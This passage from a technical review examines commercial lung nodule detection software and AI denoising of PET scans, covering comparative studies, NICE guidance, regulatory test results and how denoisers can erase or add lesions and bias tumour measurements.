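In Innsbruck, the median nodule doubling time was 329 days with Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, 381 days with Veolity and 1,106 days with contextflow. Doctors would have stopped following 23 of 31 nodules based on contextflow's figures, compared with 5 of 29 based on Siemens's. The tools did not all measure the same nodules, which may explain part of the gap, but Jöbstl and colleagues found that contextflow's values were systematically higher.

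A radiologist can catch a bad measurement by checking the nodule outline it came from. In the two products that displayed outlines, the Innsbruck group rated about one in eight as poor or failed. The version of contextflow they tested showed no outline, and only Veolity let the user correct the outline. With the other two products, a radiologist who distrusts the measurement has to measure the nodule by hand.

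### Where the software goes wrong

AI tools are known to perform less well on subsolid nodules. Some of these nodules appear as a faint haze, called ground glass, through which the vessels remain visible, and others have a solid core inside the haze. The edge of the haze is hard to locate, and the size and growth of the core are important signs of an invasive cancer. Clinical experts told NICE that subsolid nodules may be especially hard for software to detect on the low-dose scans used in screening.

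The evidence is less uniform than the warning suggests. In Innsbruck, AI-Rad Companion missed 30 nodules that another tool found. Six of these were pure ground glass, a higher share than among the nodules missed by the other two products. But people also miss ground-glass nodules. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists for pulmonary nodule detection* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) compared two Japanese products with two radiologists on 102 patients. The radiologist with 19 years' experience was much less likely to find a ground-glass nodule than a solid one, whereas finding ground-glass nodules was not among the software's clearest weaknesses.

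One of those weaknesses was in the centre of the lung, where the vessels are large and crowded. The odds of Fujifilm's product finding a nodule there were about a third of the odds nearer the edge. Software can also include a vessel in a nodule's outline, which inflates the nodule's measured volume, or mistake the point where a vessel branches for a nodule. Veolity marked at least one vessel as a nodule in 18% of the Innsbruck scans, compared with 4% to 6% for the other products.

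Diseased lungs contain many things that look like nodules. NICE's experts named asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and granulomatous disease, in which inflammation leaves small lumps. People with these conditions are also more likely to have a real nodule missed, so they might gain most from software, even though it is most likely to be wrong when used on their scans.

Overall, the Japanese radiologists found 90% and 94% of the nodules, and the two products found 89% and 80%. The larger gap was in false marks. The radiologists made 1.6 and 3.6 per scan, and the software 5.3 and 8.0. The test was hard on the software because the slices were 5 mm thick, and all the patients had confirmed or suspected cancer. Six of them accounted for 138 of the 353 nodules. Even so, the software and the radiologists tended to miss different nodules, and Watanabe and colleagues recommend using the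 products as a complement to a radiologist. (Plusman's product was also poor at finding masses of 3 cm or more, which a radiologist is unlikely to overlook.)

### The cost of an extra nodule

A radiologist can reject a false mark in a few seconds. The consequences are more serious if the radiologist accepts the mark and includes the nodule in the report.

About a third of chest CTs show a nodule, and more than 95% of nodules are benign, according to *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic using veye lung nodule volumetry*. Ye and colleagues cite a Korean hospital that scanned 6,406 people without symptoms and found nodules in 35% and lung cancer in 0.36%, or roughly one cancer per hundred people with a nodule.

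The others may need repeat scans to show that their nodule isn't growing, and each scan exposes them to more radiation. A patient expert told NICE that the wait causes anxiety, especially for people who had the scan for another reason, and that a clear follow-up scan reduces the anxiety but doesn't remove it. In a feasibility study for the main American screening trial, 7% of participants with a false-positive CT had an invasive procedure as a result.

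In the earlier example of 10,000 people at lung screening, 50 had cancer. Suppose that software raises the radiologists' sensitivity by 10 percentage points and lowers their specificity by 5. (These changes are invented, but the direction is typical.) The programme then finds five more cancers and calls back about 500 more people without cancer. Finding those five cancers early is worth a lot, since screening with low-dose CT reduced deaths from lung cancer by 16% in the pooled trials that Sakoda and Henderson review. Whether it justifies repeat scans and worry for 500 people can depend on the group of patients.

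### What NICE allows, and why

NICE published its guidance on nodule software, DG55, in July 2023. The rules in its *Recommendations* depend on why the person is having the scan.

Hospitals may use the software alongside a clinician's review in targeted screening, which England offers to people at high risk of lung cancer, but they should collect further evidence while they do. NICE did not go as far as recommending this use. Hospitals may use the 11 listed products only in research when a person has symptoms that suggest lung cancer or has a chest CT for an unrelated reason, such as an injury or a heart problem.

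NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the reasons. Five screening studies of four products compared readers with and without software, counting results per person. In nearly all of them, readers with software had higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The only study of people with symptoms had similar results, but the committee did not want to rely on it and doubted that the screening results would apply outside screening. People scanned for other reasons more often have diseased lungs, their scans use a different dose and sometimes an injected contrast agent, and the reader may not specialise in chest CT.

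NICE's assessors also built an economic model. No single product had enough data, so they modelled a hypothetical one costing £2 per scan in screening and £3.34 elsewhere. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. In the model, using software for screening was slightly cheaper and slightly more effective than clinicians alone, and changing the assumptions did not reverse this. Outside screening, software slightly reduced QALYs.

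A tool that can find more cancers could still leave patients worse off overall. The model subtracts a little quality of life from everyone under CT surveillance to reflect their anxiety. If the software leads to unnecessary surveillance for enough people, these small losses can outweigh the benefit to the few whose cancer it helps to find.

The committee called the loss "uncertain but possible". Most alternative assumptions made the loss smaller. The model also assumed that 95% of people with symptoms have a nodule, which the clinical experts thought was too high. The research-only rule is therefore based on a lack of evidence and a plausible route to harm, and nobody has shown that the software harms these patients.

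Under NICE's position on fractures, mainly non-specialists use the software, whereas hospitals may use nodule software routinely only in screening, where the readers are specialists in chest CT. This difference makes sense because a false alarm about a lung can mean months of surveillance, while one about a wrist usually ends at the fracture clinic.

The rules have not changed since then. The update history in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software* (2023) lists only a minor change in December 2025, when the guidance moved to a new series and became HTG687. But the rules affect a growing number of people, because the UK began a national rollout of lung screening in 2023 and expects to complete it by 2030.

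NHS England has also started an 18-month pilot at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI and robot pilot to help detect lung cancer sooner*. Software flags the nodules most likely to be cancer, and a robotic camera guides the biopsy. The pilot may well help patients, but it won't settle NICE's question about detection software outside screening, because it uses the two technologies together and so can't easily show what the software's marks contribute.

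In its *Recommendations for further research*, NICE also calls for studies that compare clinicians with and without software, ideally using more than one product. It wants these studies to report results per person and to give separate figures for experienced and inexperienced readers. The Innsbruck study compared three products and the Japanese study compared software with radiologists, but neither compared clinicians with and without software.

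### Seven studies and two generations of software

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, published one in October 2026 on radiologists reading the same scans with and without software. (This is a different Singh from the one who studied scans with the vessels suppressed.) They found seven studies with 805 patients. The table names each by its first author:

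| Study | Software | Arrangement | Sensitivity, alone → with software | False positives per scan, alone → with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foti, 2010 | Older type | Second reader | 74% → 86% | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Roos, 2010 | Older type | Second reader | 53% → 69% | 1.15 → 1.45 |
| Bogoni, 2012 | Older type | Second reader | 44% → 57% | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| Kozuka, 2020 | Deep learning | Second reader | 21% → 38% | 1.11 → 2.97 |
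| Takaishi, 2020 | Vessel suppression | Concurrent reader | 72% → 84% | Not reported |
| Hsu, 2021 | Vessel suppression and marks | Second reader | 64% → 82% | Not reported |
| Hsu, 2021 | Vessel suppression and marks | Concurrent reader | 64% → 80% | Not reported |
| Murchison, 2022 | Deep learning | Concurrent reader | 72% → 80% | 0.11 → 0.16 |

Sensitivity rose in every study. The main result is that radiologists found 39% more nodules with software than without it (ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). False positives rose in four of the five studies that reported them. The studies counted false positives in different ways, so the numbers in different rows aren't comparable, and Singh and colleagues were right not to combine them.

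The 1.39 figure is less reliable than it appears. It comes from only three of the seven studies (Foti, Bogoni and Kozuka), because the others did not report the necessary counts. Foti and Bogoni tested software from 2012 or earlier, which used older methods. Kozuka supplied more than half of the readings, and its two readers were relatively inexperienced and found only 21% of the nodules unaided.

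Kozuka's readers improved by a factor of 1.8 and Foti's by 1.2, but their gains in percentage points were fairly close, at 17 and 12. A low starting point inflates a ratio, so the pooled gain of 14 percentage points is a better summary. It is also in line with the gains of 5 to 20 points for clinically important nodules that Singh and colleagues cite from the screening review by Geppert and colleagues.

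The confidence interval is probably also too narrow. The same readers read the same scans twice, so the readings are not independent, and Singh and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this. They call their results exploratory.

Another problem is that the meta-analysis counts nodules rather than patients. NICE's committee wanted results per person because the largest nodule usually determines the next step in care. If a radiologist has already seen a 10 mm nodule, finding three tiny ones in the same patient raises sensitivity but may not change the patient's care. Patients in Kozuka's study had more than six nodules each on average. Software also helped with nodules of about 5 mm or less, where the pooled gain was 16 points, but screening programmes don't routinely act on nodules that small.

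Murchison's study is probably the best guide to how specialists perform with a modern product. It tested deep-learning software in the UK with two chest radiologists who each had at least nine years' experience. The main analysis covered nodules large enough to need action. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 8 percentage points, with roughly one extra false positive for every 20 scans.

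*A Systematic Review of AI Performance in Lung Cancer Detection on CT Thorax* (2025) covers 14 studies and 10,217 nodules. It gives no pooled estimate because the studies differed too much in design, patients and outcomes.

### Second reading, concurrent reading and experience

In Singh and colleagues' review, sensitivity with software ranged from 38% to 86% in second reading and from 80% to 84% in concurrent reading. That makes concurrent reading look more dependable, but the difference probably has little to do with the arrangement. All the concurrent studies that the review lists date from 2020 or later, while most of the second-reading studies used older software. (The review also isn't consistent about Murchison's study, which it lists under concurrent reading in one place and describes as second reading in another.)

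Hsu's study in Taiwan gives a fairer comparison because the same six readers used the same software as both a second reader and a concurrent reader. Their sensitivity was 64% unaided, 82% with the software as a second reader and 80% with it as a concurrent reader. That difference of two percentage points is small enough to accept if concurrent reading saves time.

The software's effect on reading time is uncertain. Second reading took an average of 78 seconds longer per scan than unaided reading across three studies, in which an unaided reading took about two to four minutes. Concurrent reading was an average of 11 seconds faster than unaided reading across two studies. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that software leaves reading time unchanged. For concurrent reading, the confidence interval runs from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower,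 so the estimate provides almost no information about the effect on reading time.

NICE reviewed nine studies on reading time, and all suggested that software made reading faster. At least part of each comparison took place in laboratory-like conditions, with no interruptions and no effect on patient care. The committee concluded that the time saving still needed to be confirmed in screening and was uncertain in other settings.

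Little is known about the effect on reading time, so the main argument for second reading is the radiologist's independent first look, which also keeps trainees practising searching for nodules. A department that expects its radiologists to catch nodules the software misses has good reason to accept a slower reading, while one that mainly wants more consistent measurements loses less by showing the software's marks from the start.

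Junior readers seem to gain more from the software than senior ones. Singh and colleagues report a gain of 17 percentage points for less experienced readers, based on three studies, and 11 points for senior readers, based only on Hsu's study. They warn against comparing the two figures because the studies define experience differently. A radiologist with five years' experience counts as junior in Kozuka's study and senior in Hsu's. Singh and colleagues also cite a more recent study in which software raised residents' detection rate from 64% to 77% but left senior radiologists' rate largely unchanged. Recommendations for follow-up scans also became more frequent.

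Experience affects false alarms as well as misses. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the radiologist with 5 years' experience found slightly more nodules than the one with 19, but also made more than twice as many false marks. Two readers are too few to establish a pattern, but if less experienced readers tend to mark too much, a tool that offers them more candidates could increase their false marks.

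### Results from screening programmes

More than 15 certified nodule algorithms were available in Europe by 2025, according to the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*. The paper calls their performance promising but notes that the evidence came from retrospective studies, which use old scans.

Ye and colleagues describe research closer to practice. A randomised trial in a health screening population found that software helped readers detect more nodules that needed action, without a significant rise in false referrals. But the readers used chest X-rays, which show far fewer small nodules than CT does, so the result may not hold for CT.

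In a Chinese screening cohort, reading CT scans with AI gave more positive results and found more cancers than manual reading. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce deaths, because some early cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

The Korean screening project, which used concurrent reading, had less encouraging results. Readers found more nodules with the software, but their sensitivity and specificity for lung cancer did not clearly improve. The software did reduce differences between institutions in how many people they called positive. This matters to participants because whether they are called back should not depend on where their scan was read.

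## Noise removal in PET images

The British nodule guideline recommends PET-CT for patients with large, suspicious nodules, to show how much tracer the nodule has taken up. If the department uses a denoiser, the physician judges uptake from an image that a neural network has altered.

### From the tracer to the image

Most PET scans use a radioactive glucose called fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG), whose radioactivity comes from a fluorine atom. When the atom decays, it emits a positron, the antimatter counterpart of an electron. The positron usually meets an electron within about a millimetre. Both disappear, producing two photons that travel in almost exactly opposite directions.

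A ring of detectors surrounds the patient. When two detectors each register a photon within a few billionths of a second of each other, the scanner records one count and treats the decay as having happened somewhere on the line between them. Many scanners also measure the difference between the photons' arrival times, which narrows down the position on the line. This is called time of flight.

One count gives very little information, but a tumour full of tracer produces thousands of lines that cross in the same place. A reconstruction program turns the lines into an image. It starts with a rough image, calculates which counts that image would have produced, compares them with the recorded counts and corrects the image. It repeats these steps several times. It also uses the CT scan to allow for photons that the body absorbed.

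Radioactive decay is random, so two identical scans never give identical counts. If a small region produces N counts on average, the number in any one scan typically differs from that average by about √N. The relative noise is therefore

√N / N = 1 / √N

Reducing the counts to a quarter doubles the relative noise, for example from 10% with 100 counts to 20% with 25. Reducing them to 1% makes the relative noise ten times as large.

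*External phantom-based validation of a deep-learning network trained for upscaling of digital* (Braune, Hosch and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a phantom, a fluid-filled model of the torso with radioactive spheres inside. Lengthening the scan from 10 to 180 seconds reduced background noise from 79% to 13%. This sixfold drop is somewhat larger than the 4.2-fold drop the formula gives for 18 times as many counts, so the formula is only approximate for reconstructed images. Wrapping the phantom in cooling packs, to imitate an obese patient, cut the counts by almost half.

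### Shorter scans and less tracer

A department can collect more counts by injecting more tracer or by scanning for longer. More tracer exposes patients and staff to more radiation. Patients find it harder to lie still for a longer scan, and movement blurs the image. Braune and colleagues mention children who might otherwise need sedation for a whole-body scan of about 15 minutes. Denoising is meant to let departments collect fewer counts and still get a readable image.

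*Implantation of an Artificial Intelligence Denoising Algorithm Using SubtlePET™ with Various Radiotracers* (Zhang-Yin, Dragusin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hospital in Luxembourg shortened its scans by a quarter and injected less FDG after it introduced SubtlePET, a denoiser from the American company Subtle Medical. The average amount injected fell by 41% in patients with a body mass index below 25, by 32% in those between 25 and 30, and by 16% in those above 30. In the group with the lowest body mass index, the two changes together left about 44% of the previous counts. Because relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the counts, this raises the noise by about half before the software removes any of it.

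With the denoising software, the hospital scanned about 31 patients a day instead of 26, and the typical daily radiation dose fell for all nine technologists. The evidence on image quality is weaker. Physicians rated every denoised image as interpretable, but they scored only about 20 scans per tracer and knew which ones the software had processed. They noticed no missed lesions, though Zhang-Yin and colleagues acknowledge that lesions could still be missed.

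### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

The full-count and low-count images in a training pair come from the same scan, so they show the same patient, position and tumours and differ only in noise.

The network uses each pixel in the low-count image and its neighbours to estimate how much of the pixel's value is noise, then subtracts that amount. Engineers call this residual learning. SubtlePET works this way, according to Innolitics' *SubtlePET*, which reproduces the FDA's 2018 summary of the product. Residual learning makes training easier because the low-count image is already roughly right, so the network only has to learn the correction.

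The training program then compares the result with the full-count image. It squares the difference between the two at each pixel, and the average of these squares is the error that training reduces. Squaring penalises big mistakes much more than small ones, since a difference of 4 adds sixteen times as much to the error as a difference of 1.

Networks vary in how much of the body they process at once. A research network at Lausanne University Hospital processes small overlapping cubes, 64 pixels on each side, because a whole-body image would not fit in the computer's memory. It then combines the cubes into one image. Some denoisers also use the CT scan, which shows the boundaries between organs.

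The full-count image only approximates the truth because it also contains noise, and a hospital that already scans quickly has noisier images to train on. *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET* (Silva, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained at the Champalimaud centre in Lisbon on standard scans of 70 seconds per section of the body, while similar studies describe two to three minutes as normal.

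### Why squared error produces an average

Suppose that 100 low-count scans show the same faint spot. In 20 of these patients the spot is a lesion, and the full-count image shows it with a contrast of 5, meaning 5 units brighter than the surrounding tissue. In the other 80 it is noise, and the full-count image shows nothing there, a contrast of 0. (The numbers are invented.) The network receives the same input in all 100 cases, so it has to give the same output x in all of them. Its average squared error is

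0.2 × (x − 5)² + 0.8 × x²

| Contrast in the output | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 |

The error is smallest at x = 0.2 × 5 = 1, the average of the possible true contrasts weighted by their probabilities. Training therefore pushes the network towards a contrast of 1, although none of the 100 patients has a spot with that contrast. A physician may well overlook such a faint spot. It also looks the same as a lesion that certainly has a contrast of 1, so the physician cannot tell from the image that there was a one-in-five chance of a much brighter spot.

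An average is suitable for some purposes. The total brightness in the output is correct across the 100 patients, so denoised images should probably also give accurate measurements of large, uniform regions. In Lisbon, the average SUV in the liver and lungs after denoising was within 5% of the value on the standard scan.

Averaging also explains why denoised images look smooth. The grain in a full-count image is unpredictable, so the best the network can do is output the average, which has no grain. In Silva and colleagues' study, the denoised images were smoother than the standard scans the network had learned from, with about twice the signal-to-noise ratio in the liver.

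### Adversarial training

Developers can make the output look more like a real scan by training the denoiser alongside a second network, a setup called a generative adversarial network. The second network learns to tell real full-count images from denoised ones, and the denoiser is penalized whenever the second network correctly identifies a denoised image.

In the example, real images have a spot with a contrast of 5 or no spot at all. A smudge with a contrast of 1 gives the denoiser away, so it has to learn to produce one or the other. These are three ways it could do so:

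| What the denoiser shows | Real lesions visible, of 20 | False lesions, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A clear lesion every time | 20 | 80 |
| Nothing every time | 0 | 0 |
| A clear lesion in a random fifth of cases | 4 | 16 |

The random option is the hardest for the opponent to detect, because the denoised images then contain lesions exactly as often as real images do. Yet 16 of the 20 lesions they show are false, and 16 of the 20 real ones are missing. The images look perfectly realistic as a group and are wrong for about a third of the patients. (A network with no built-in randomness would not toss a coin, but meaningless details of the noise could have much the same effect.)

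Developers usually limit the problem by combining the two penalties. The Lausanne network, for example, was trained with both squared error and an adversarial network. Silva and colleagues avoided adversarial networks because it is hard to ensure that their output is accurate.

The same trade-off affects diffusion models, which build an image by refining random noise step by step. In *DREAM*, a position paper on AI-generated content in nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) show the same low-count PET scan processed separately by a diffusion model and a more conventional network. The diffusion model gave clearer anatomy but also more false content. They note that running a model several times and averaging the results reduces invented detail. In the example above, though, averaging would turn the spot back into a smudge with a contrast of about 1.

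### Added lesions, erased lesions and wrong SUVs

Xia and colleagues use the narrow definition of hallucination, which covers only realistic-looking features that AI has added, judged against a reference scan. They found that AI in nuclear medicine rarely adds anything as large as an organ. Typical hallucinations are small hot spots that look like lesions.

This definition is meant to exclude two other denoiser errors, which Xia and colleagues class as general errors or biases. A denoiser can erase a real lesion, and it can make SUVs too high or too low throughout an image that otherwise looks correct.

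Zhang-Yin and colleagues apply "AI hallucination" to over-smoothing that blurs or removes subtle lesions, which Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition. A hospital therefore needs to ask whether a claim that a product doesn't hallucinate means that it adds nothing to the image, or that it neither adds nor removes anything.

The errors also harm patients in different ways. A false lesion in the liver could make a treatable cancer look as if it has spread, but the physician can at least see the spot and check it, which isn't possible with an erased lesion. A wrong SUV matters most when doctors compare two scans to see whether treatment is working, because a tumour can seem to respond when only the processing has changed.

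Measuring hallucinations is still difficult. Xia and colleagues discuss a "hallucination index", which compares the range of pixel values in a processed image with that in a reference image after matching the noise in the two. A lower index suggests less invented content, but nobody has established what level is unacceptable. The index also gives a false spot in the liver the same weight as one in the bowel, where it would matter less. Most importantly, it needs a full-count reference image, which a hospital that has shortened its scans no longer has. Xia and colleagues warn that without a reference, realistic hallucinations can mislead even expert readers.

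### The tests behind SubtleHD-PET

The FDA (2026) cleared Subtle Medical's newer denoiser, SubtleHD-PET, on 14 May 2026 for PET images made with any tracer. The company had to submit test results, and its summary of them is public (K254013). For the first version of SubtlePET in 2018, it submitted only bench tests, including checks that the software worked and measurements of noise on existing scans.

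SubtleHD-PET contains two networks, one that uses only the PET image and one that also uses the CT scan. Subtle Medical tested the first on 203 examinations and the second on 122. The patients were 2 to 88 years old, and none had contributed to the training data. The scanners came from four manufacturers, and some scans had only 10% to 75% of the usual counts.

The company's target for noise removal was an average improvement of at least 1 decibel in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure. One decibel corresponds to a reduction of about a fifth in squared error. The networks achieved average improvements of 1.9 decibels without CT and 1.2 with it, but the ranges show that each network increased the error in at least one case.

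Nuclear medicine physicians then viewed the original and denoised images side by side. They rated the quality and counted the lesions to find any that the software had added or removed. They found no false positives or false negatives.

This is reassuring, but the test was easy. A physician who sees a lesion on the original image knows where to look on the denoised one, and may accept a faint trace there that would otherwise go unnoticed. In a hospital, the physician may read mainly the denoised image. The summary also omits the number of physicians and lesions, so it is unclear how many chances the software had to make an error. Even if each examination counts as one chance, finding no errors in 203 examinations is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, and finding none in 122 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5%.

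Subtle Medical also compared SUVmax, the highest SUV in a lesion, before and after processing:

| Tracer | Main use | Average change, PET only | Average change, PET and CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDG | Most cancers | +0.94% | −2.17% |
| 18F-DCFPyL | Prostate cancer | −0.66% | −6.74% |
| 68Ga-PSMA | Prostate cancer | +2.32% | Not reported |
| 18F-Choline | Prostate cancer | −1.03% | Not reported |
| 68Ga-Dotatate | Neuroendocrine tumours | −1.53% | +1.00% |
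| 18F-DOPA | Brain and neuroendocrine tumours | +2.25% | Not reported |

The largest change, −6.74%, would turn an SUVmax of 10 into 9.3. A decrease isn't necessarily an error, because SUVmax comes from a single pixel and noise tends to push the highest pixel up. The more serious limitation is again that these changes are averages. If the software raised one lesion's SUVmax by 20% and lowered another's by 20%, the average change would be zero. The physician needs to know how far off the value for a single lesion can be, which the summary doesn't include.

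The scanner's reconstruction method also affects the result. The test data covered 12 methods, and noise fell with all of them, but the software performed less well with one called VPFX + PSF, which some GE scanners use. Subtle Medical advises caution there. The software keeps the original images beside the enhanced ones, so a comparison is always possible. (The clearance also covers some pre-agreed changes to the software, including extra strength settings.)

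### Certain readings of uncertain scans

Faist, Gnesin and colleagues (2025), in *Lung lesion detectability on images obtained from decimated and CNN-based denoised [18F]-FDG*, tested how far a hospital could reduce the tracer before physicians started missing lesions. They used FDG scans of 49 patients in Lausanne, who had 141 lung lesions in total. They randomly discarded recorded events to simulate scans with 30%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the injected activity, and made a denoised copy of every version.

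Two physicians scored each lesion as positive, probably positive, probably negative or negative without knowing which version they were looking at, and a third physician settled disagreements. The share of lesions they called positive or probably positive stayed steady down to 30% of the activity without denoising and down to 10% with it.

So denoising allowed a further threefold reduction, which is a real benefit. (Strictly, "held up" means that the difference from the full scan was not statistically significant, and a larger study might have detected one.) The results at 1% are more worrying:

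| | Full activity | 1% of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or probably positive, original image | 66% | 33% |
| Positive or probably positive, denoised image | 68% | 33% |
| Uncertain ("probably" either way), original image | 23% | 43% |
| Uncertain ("probably" either way), denoised image | Roughly the same at every level | Roughly the same at every level |

At 1% of the activity, the physicians called about 47 of the 141 lesions positive, half as many as on the full scan, whether or not the software had denoised the image. They were often unsure when they read the grainy images, as they should have been, but were about as certain with the denoised images as with the full scan.

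Physicians can tell from visible noise that a PET scan contains too little information. A denoiser removes the noise but can't recover the missing information. A physician who is unsure about a grainy image can ask for a longer scan or examine the CT more closely, but one who sees a clean image with no lesion has no reason to do either.

Faist and colleagues count the extra certainty as an advantage. This seems fair at 10% of the activity, where the physicians' calls were still close to those on the full scan, but at 1% the certainty was unjustified. Hospitals are unlikely to scan patients with so little tracer, but a small lesion deep inside a heavy patient may also produce very few counts in an ordinary scan, and the image around it would look just as clean.

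As the counts fell, lesion scores without denoising moved gradually from positive through uncertain to negative, while scores with denoising tended to change abruptly from one end of the scale to the other. In one patient, a small lesion with faint uptake disappeared at the lowest count levels because the network removed its remaining signal as noise.

The physicians saw no false lesions in any version, but this is limited evidence because they were scoring lesions they had already located on CT, and every patient had at least one. The study therefore can't show how often denoised low-dose scans would cause false alarms in healthy people, which anyone planning a screening programme would need to know. The network was also trained on scans from only 16 people, 4 of whom had received FDG, and none of those scans were at 1% or 2%. Two of the co-authors worked for Siemens, which made the scanners.

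### Comparing a denoiser with a second look

A physician who reads the same scan twice doesn't always reach the same conclusion, so some differences between the readings of a standard scan and its denoised version would have appeared without any software. Studies often count all of these differences as the software's mistakes because they treat the reading of the standard scan as the truth. Silva and colleagues measured how many of the differences would have appeared anyway.

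They tested their Lisbon network on 25 cancer patients, using 20 or 30 seconds of data for each section of the body instead of 70. Three experienced physicians marked suspected lesions, and a lesion counted if at least two of them marked it. The physicians also read the standard scans twice, some time apart, and found 125 lesions the first time and 111 the second, although the images were identical.

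| Images | Sensitivity and predictive value against the first standard reading | Against the second standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised, 20 seconds | 0.70 and 0.73 | 0.77 and 0.71 |
| Denoised, 30 seconds | 0.68 and 0.80 | 0.76 and 0.79 |
| Standard, the other reading | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.86 and 0.77 |

On the denoised 20-second images, the physicians found 70% of the lesions they had marked on the standard images (a sensitivity of 0.70). When they read the standard images again, they found only 80% of those lesions. The difference, about 10 percentage points, is a fairer estimate of the share of lesions missed because of the denoised images than the full 30%. With the second reading as the reference, the difference is 9 points.

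The positive predictive value, here the share of marked lesions that also appeared in the reference reading, was 17 points lower than for re-reading in one comparison and 6 points lower in the other. With only 25 patients, neither figure is precise. For the 30-second images, the gap was 10 points in one comparison, and there was no gap in the other. Silva and colleagues recommend 30 seconds because the shorter scans tended to produce more false and missed lesions.

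The missed lesions were mostly small and faint. Lesions missed on the 20-second images had an average SUVmax of 2.6, compared with 5.0 for those the physicians found. Silva and colleagues conclude that such fast scans may not suit patients being checked for the first signs that a cancer has spread.

None of this was apparent from how the images looked. On average, the physicians rated the denoised images slightly better than the standard ones, at 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5 against 3.0. In one patient, two of the three physicians gave the raw 20-second image the lowest possible score. After denoising, one physician rated it better than a standard scan and the other two rated it as equally good. But the denoised image was missing a lesion and showed another that the physicians had not seen on the standard scan.

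The study doesn't show whether denoising helped the physicians find more lesions, because Silva and colleagues considered the raw short scans too poor for clinical use and did not ask the physicians to look for lesions on them.

### Tests in which the truth is known

A phantom avoids the problem of unreliable readings, because the person who fills it knows where the tracer is and how much there is. Braune and colleagues used one with six spheres between 10 and 37 mm across. They scanned it for up to 15 minutes, made images from as little as 5 seconds of the data, and ran all the images through an adversarial network that a team in Essen had trained to turn ultra-short patient scans into normal ones.

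The network removed noise very effectively. In the hardest case, a 5-second scan of the "obese" phantom, it reduced the noise from 127% to 26%. However, it strongly underestimated the tracer concentration in spheres of 17 mm or less, although it reproduced the concentration accurately in the largest sphere. In the worst case, the smallest sphere showed a fifth of its true concentration.

Braune and colleagues found that noisy images from scans about a third of the normal length, which had not been through the network, gave SUVs closer to those of the normal scan than the network's images did. Gaussian smoothing, a traditional filter that blends each pixel with its neighbours, also distorted SUVs less than the network did at moderate settings, although its images looked worse.

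The network also made good scans worse. With inputs of 40 seconds or longer, the output looked much the same regardless of how many more counts there were. With the full 15 minutes of data, the network made the image noisier than the original. In the obese phantom with low-contrast spheres, all six spheres were visible on the original images from 20 seconds upwards, but after processing, the two smallest were below the usual visibility threshold at every scan length.

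Consistent with how such networks learn, the network had learned to produce images that look like a normal patient scan from Essen, whether the input was worse or better than that. A physician would have had little idea from the output how good the underlying scan was.

The phantom was also unusual input for a network that had only processed images of patients, and all the processed images contained strip-shaped artefacts. This was a research network built for extreme conditions, so commercial products may do much better. Still, an earlier test of the same network on patients gave similar results. The network detected 79% of the lesions, and those it missed were small with low uptake.

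Researchers can study known lesions in real anatomy by adding artificial ones to a patient's raw data before reconstruction. In *Deep learning-enhanced digital-BGO versus TOF PET/CT*, Maronnier, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues (2025) added a total of 150 lesions, 6 to 10 mm across, to data from 30 patients in Toulouse. Each patient had a 10-minute scan on a GE scanner with time of flight, then a 6-minute scan on a newer GE scanner without it. The newer scanner uses a neural network to imitate the improvement from time of flight.

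Three physicians, who did not know where the lesions were or which scanner had produced each image, found 84.67% of the lesions on the older scanner and 84.44% on the newer one. Allowing for chance, the newer scanner could be up to about 5 percentage points worse or better, which was within the 7-point difference the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

This is a good result for a scan that took 40% less time, but it reflects the scanner as a whole, not just the network. Maronnier and colleagues did not test lesion detection on the newer machine with the network switched off, so the detectors may account for much of the result. The paper also reports no false-positive rate. GE sponsored the trial and applied the network to the images itself before returning them to the hospital.

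For the smallest lesions, 6 mm across, the older scanner measured a quarter of the true SUVmax and the newer one about a third. On any PET scan, small lesions look weaker than they are because the scanner blurs them into the surrounding tissue, so a denoiser that weakens them further reduces a signal that is already low.

GE's network comes in three strengths, and the choice affects the measurements. *Deep learning-based time-of-flight (ToF) enhancement of non-ToF PET scans* (Mehranian, Wollenweber and colleagues, 2025) tested an extended version of the network. Several GE employees were on the team. The study compared SUVmax in 38 FDG lesions with the values on true time-of-flight images. On average, SUVmax was 37% too low at the low setting, 22% at medium and 6% at high. Individual lesions varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points at the high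 setting.

The four physicians in that study gave the low setting the best marks for image quality and the high setting the best marks for showing faint lesions. A department that chooses by appearance alone might therefore pick the setting that gives the least accurate tumour measurements. The department also has to keep the same setting from one scan to the next. On these averages, a tumour with a true-time-of-flight SUVmax of 10 would measure 6.3 at the low setting and 9.4 at the high one, and a doctor who didn't know the setting had changed could conclude that the cancer had become much more active.

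## How clinicians use and misuse the software's output

Clinicians accept or reject each mark made by fracture and nodule software, so the benefit to patients depends on those decisions as well as on the software's accuracy. A clinician using fracture software can find fewer fractures than the software finds alone, and sometimes fewer than they would have found without it.

### What the marks add and what they cost

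The radiologist in Langlotz's nodule example accepted every correct mark and never abandoned a correct finding, but real clinicians do neither. A more realistic calculation is

joint sensitivity = found alone + (missed alone × flagged × accepted) − (found alone × dropped)

Suppose that a clinician finds 90% of fractures alone. The software flags 60% of the ones the clinician misses, and the clinician accepts 70% of those marks. The clinician also drops 2% of their own correct findings because the software has not marked them. (All these figures are invented.) The result is

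0.90 + (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70) − (0.90 × 0.02) = 0.924

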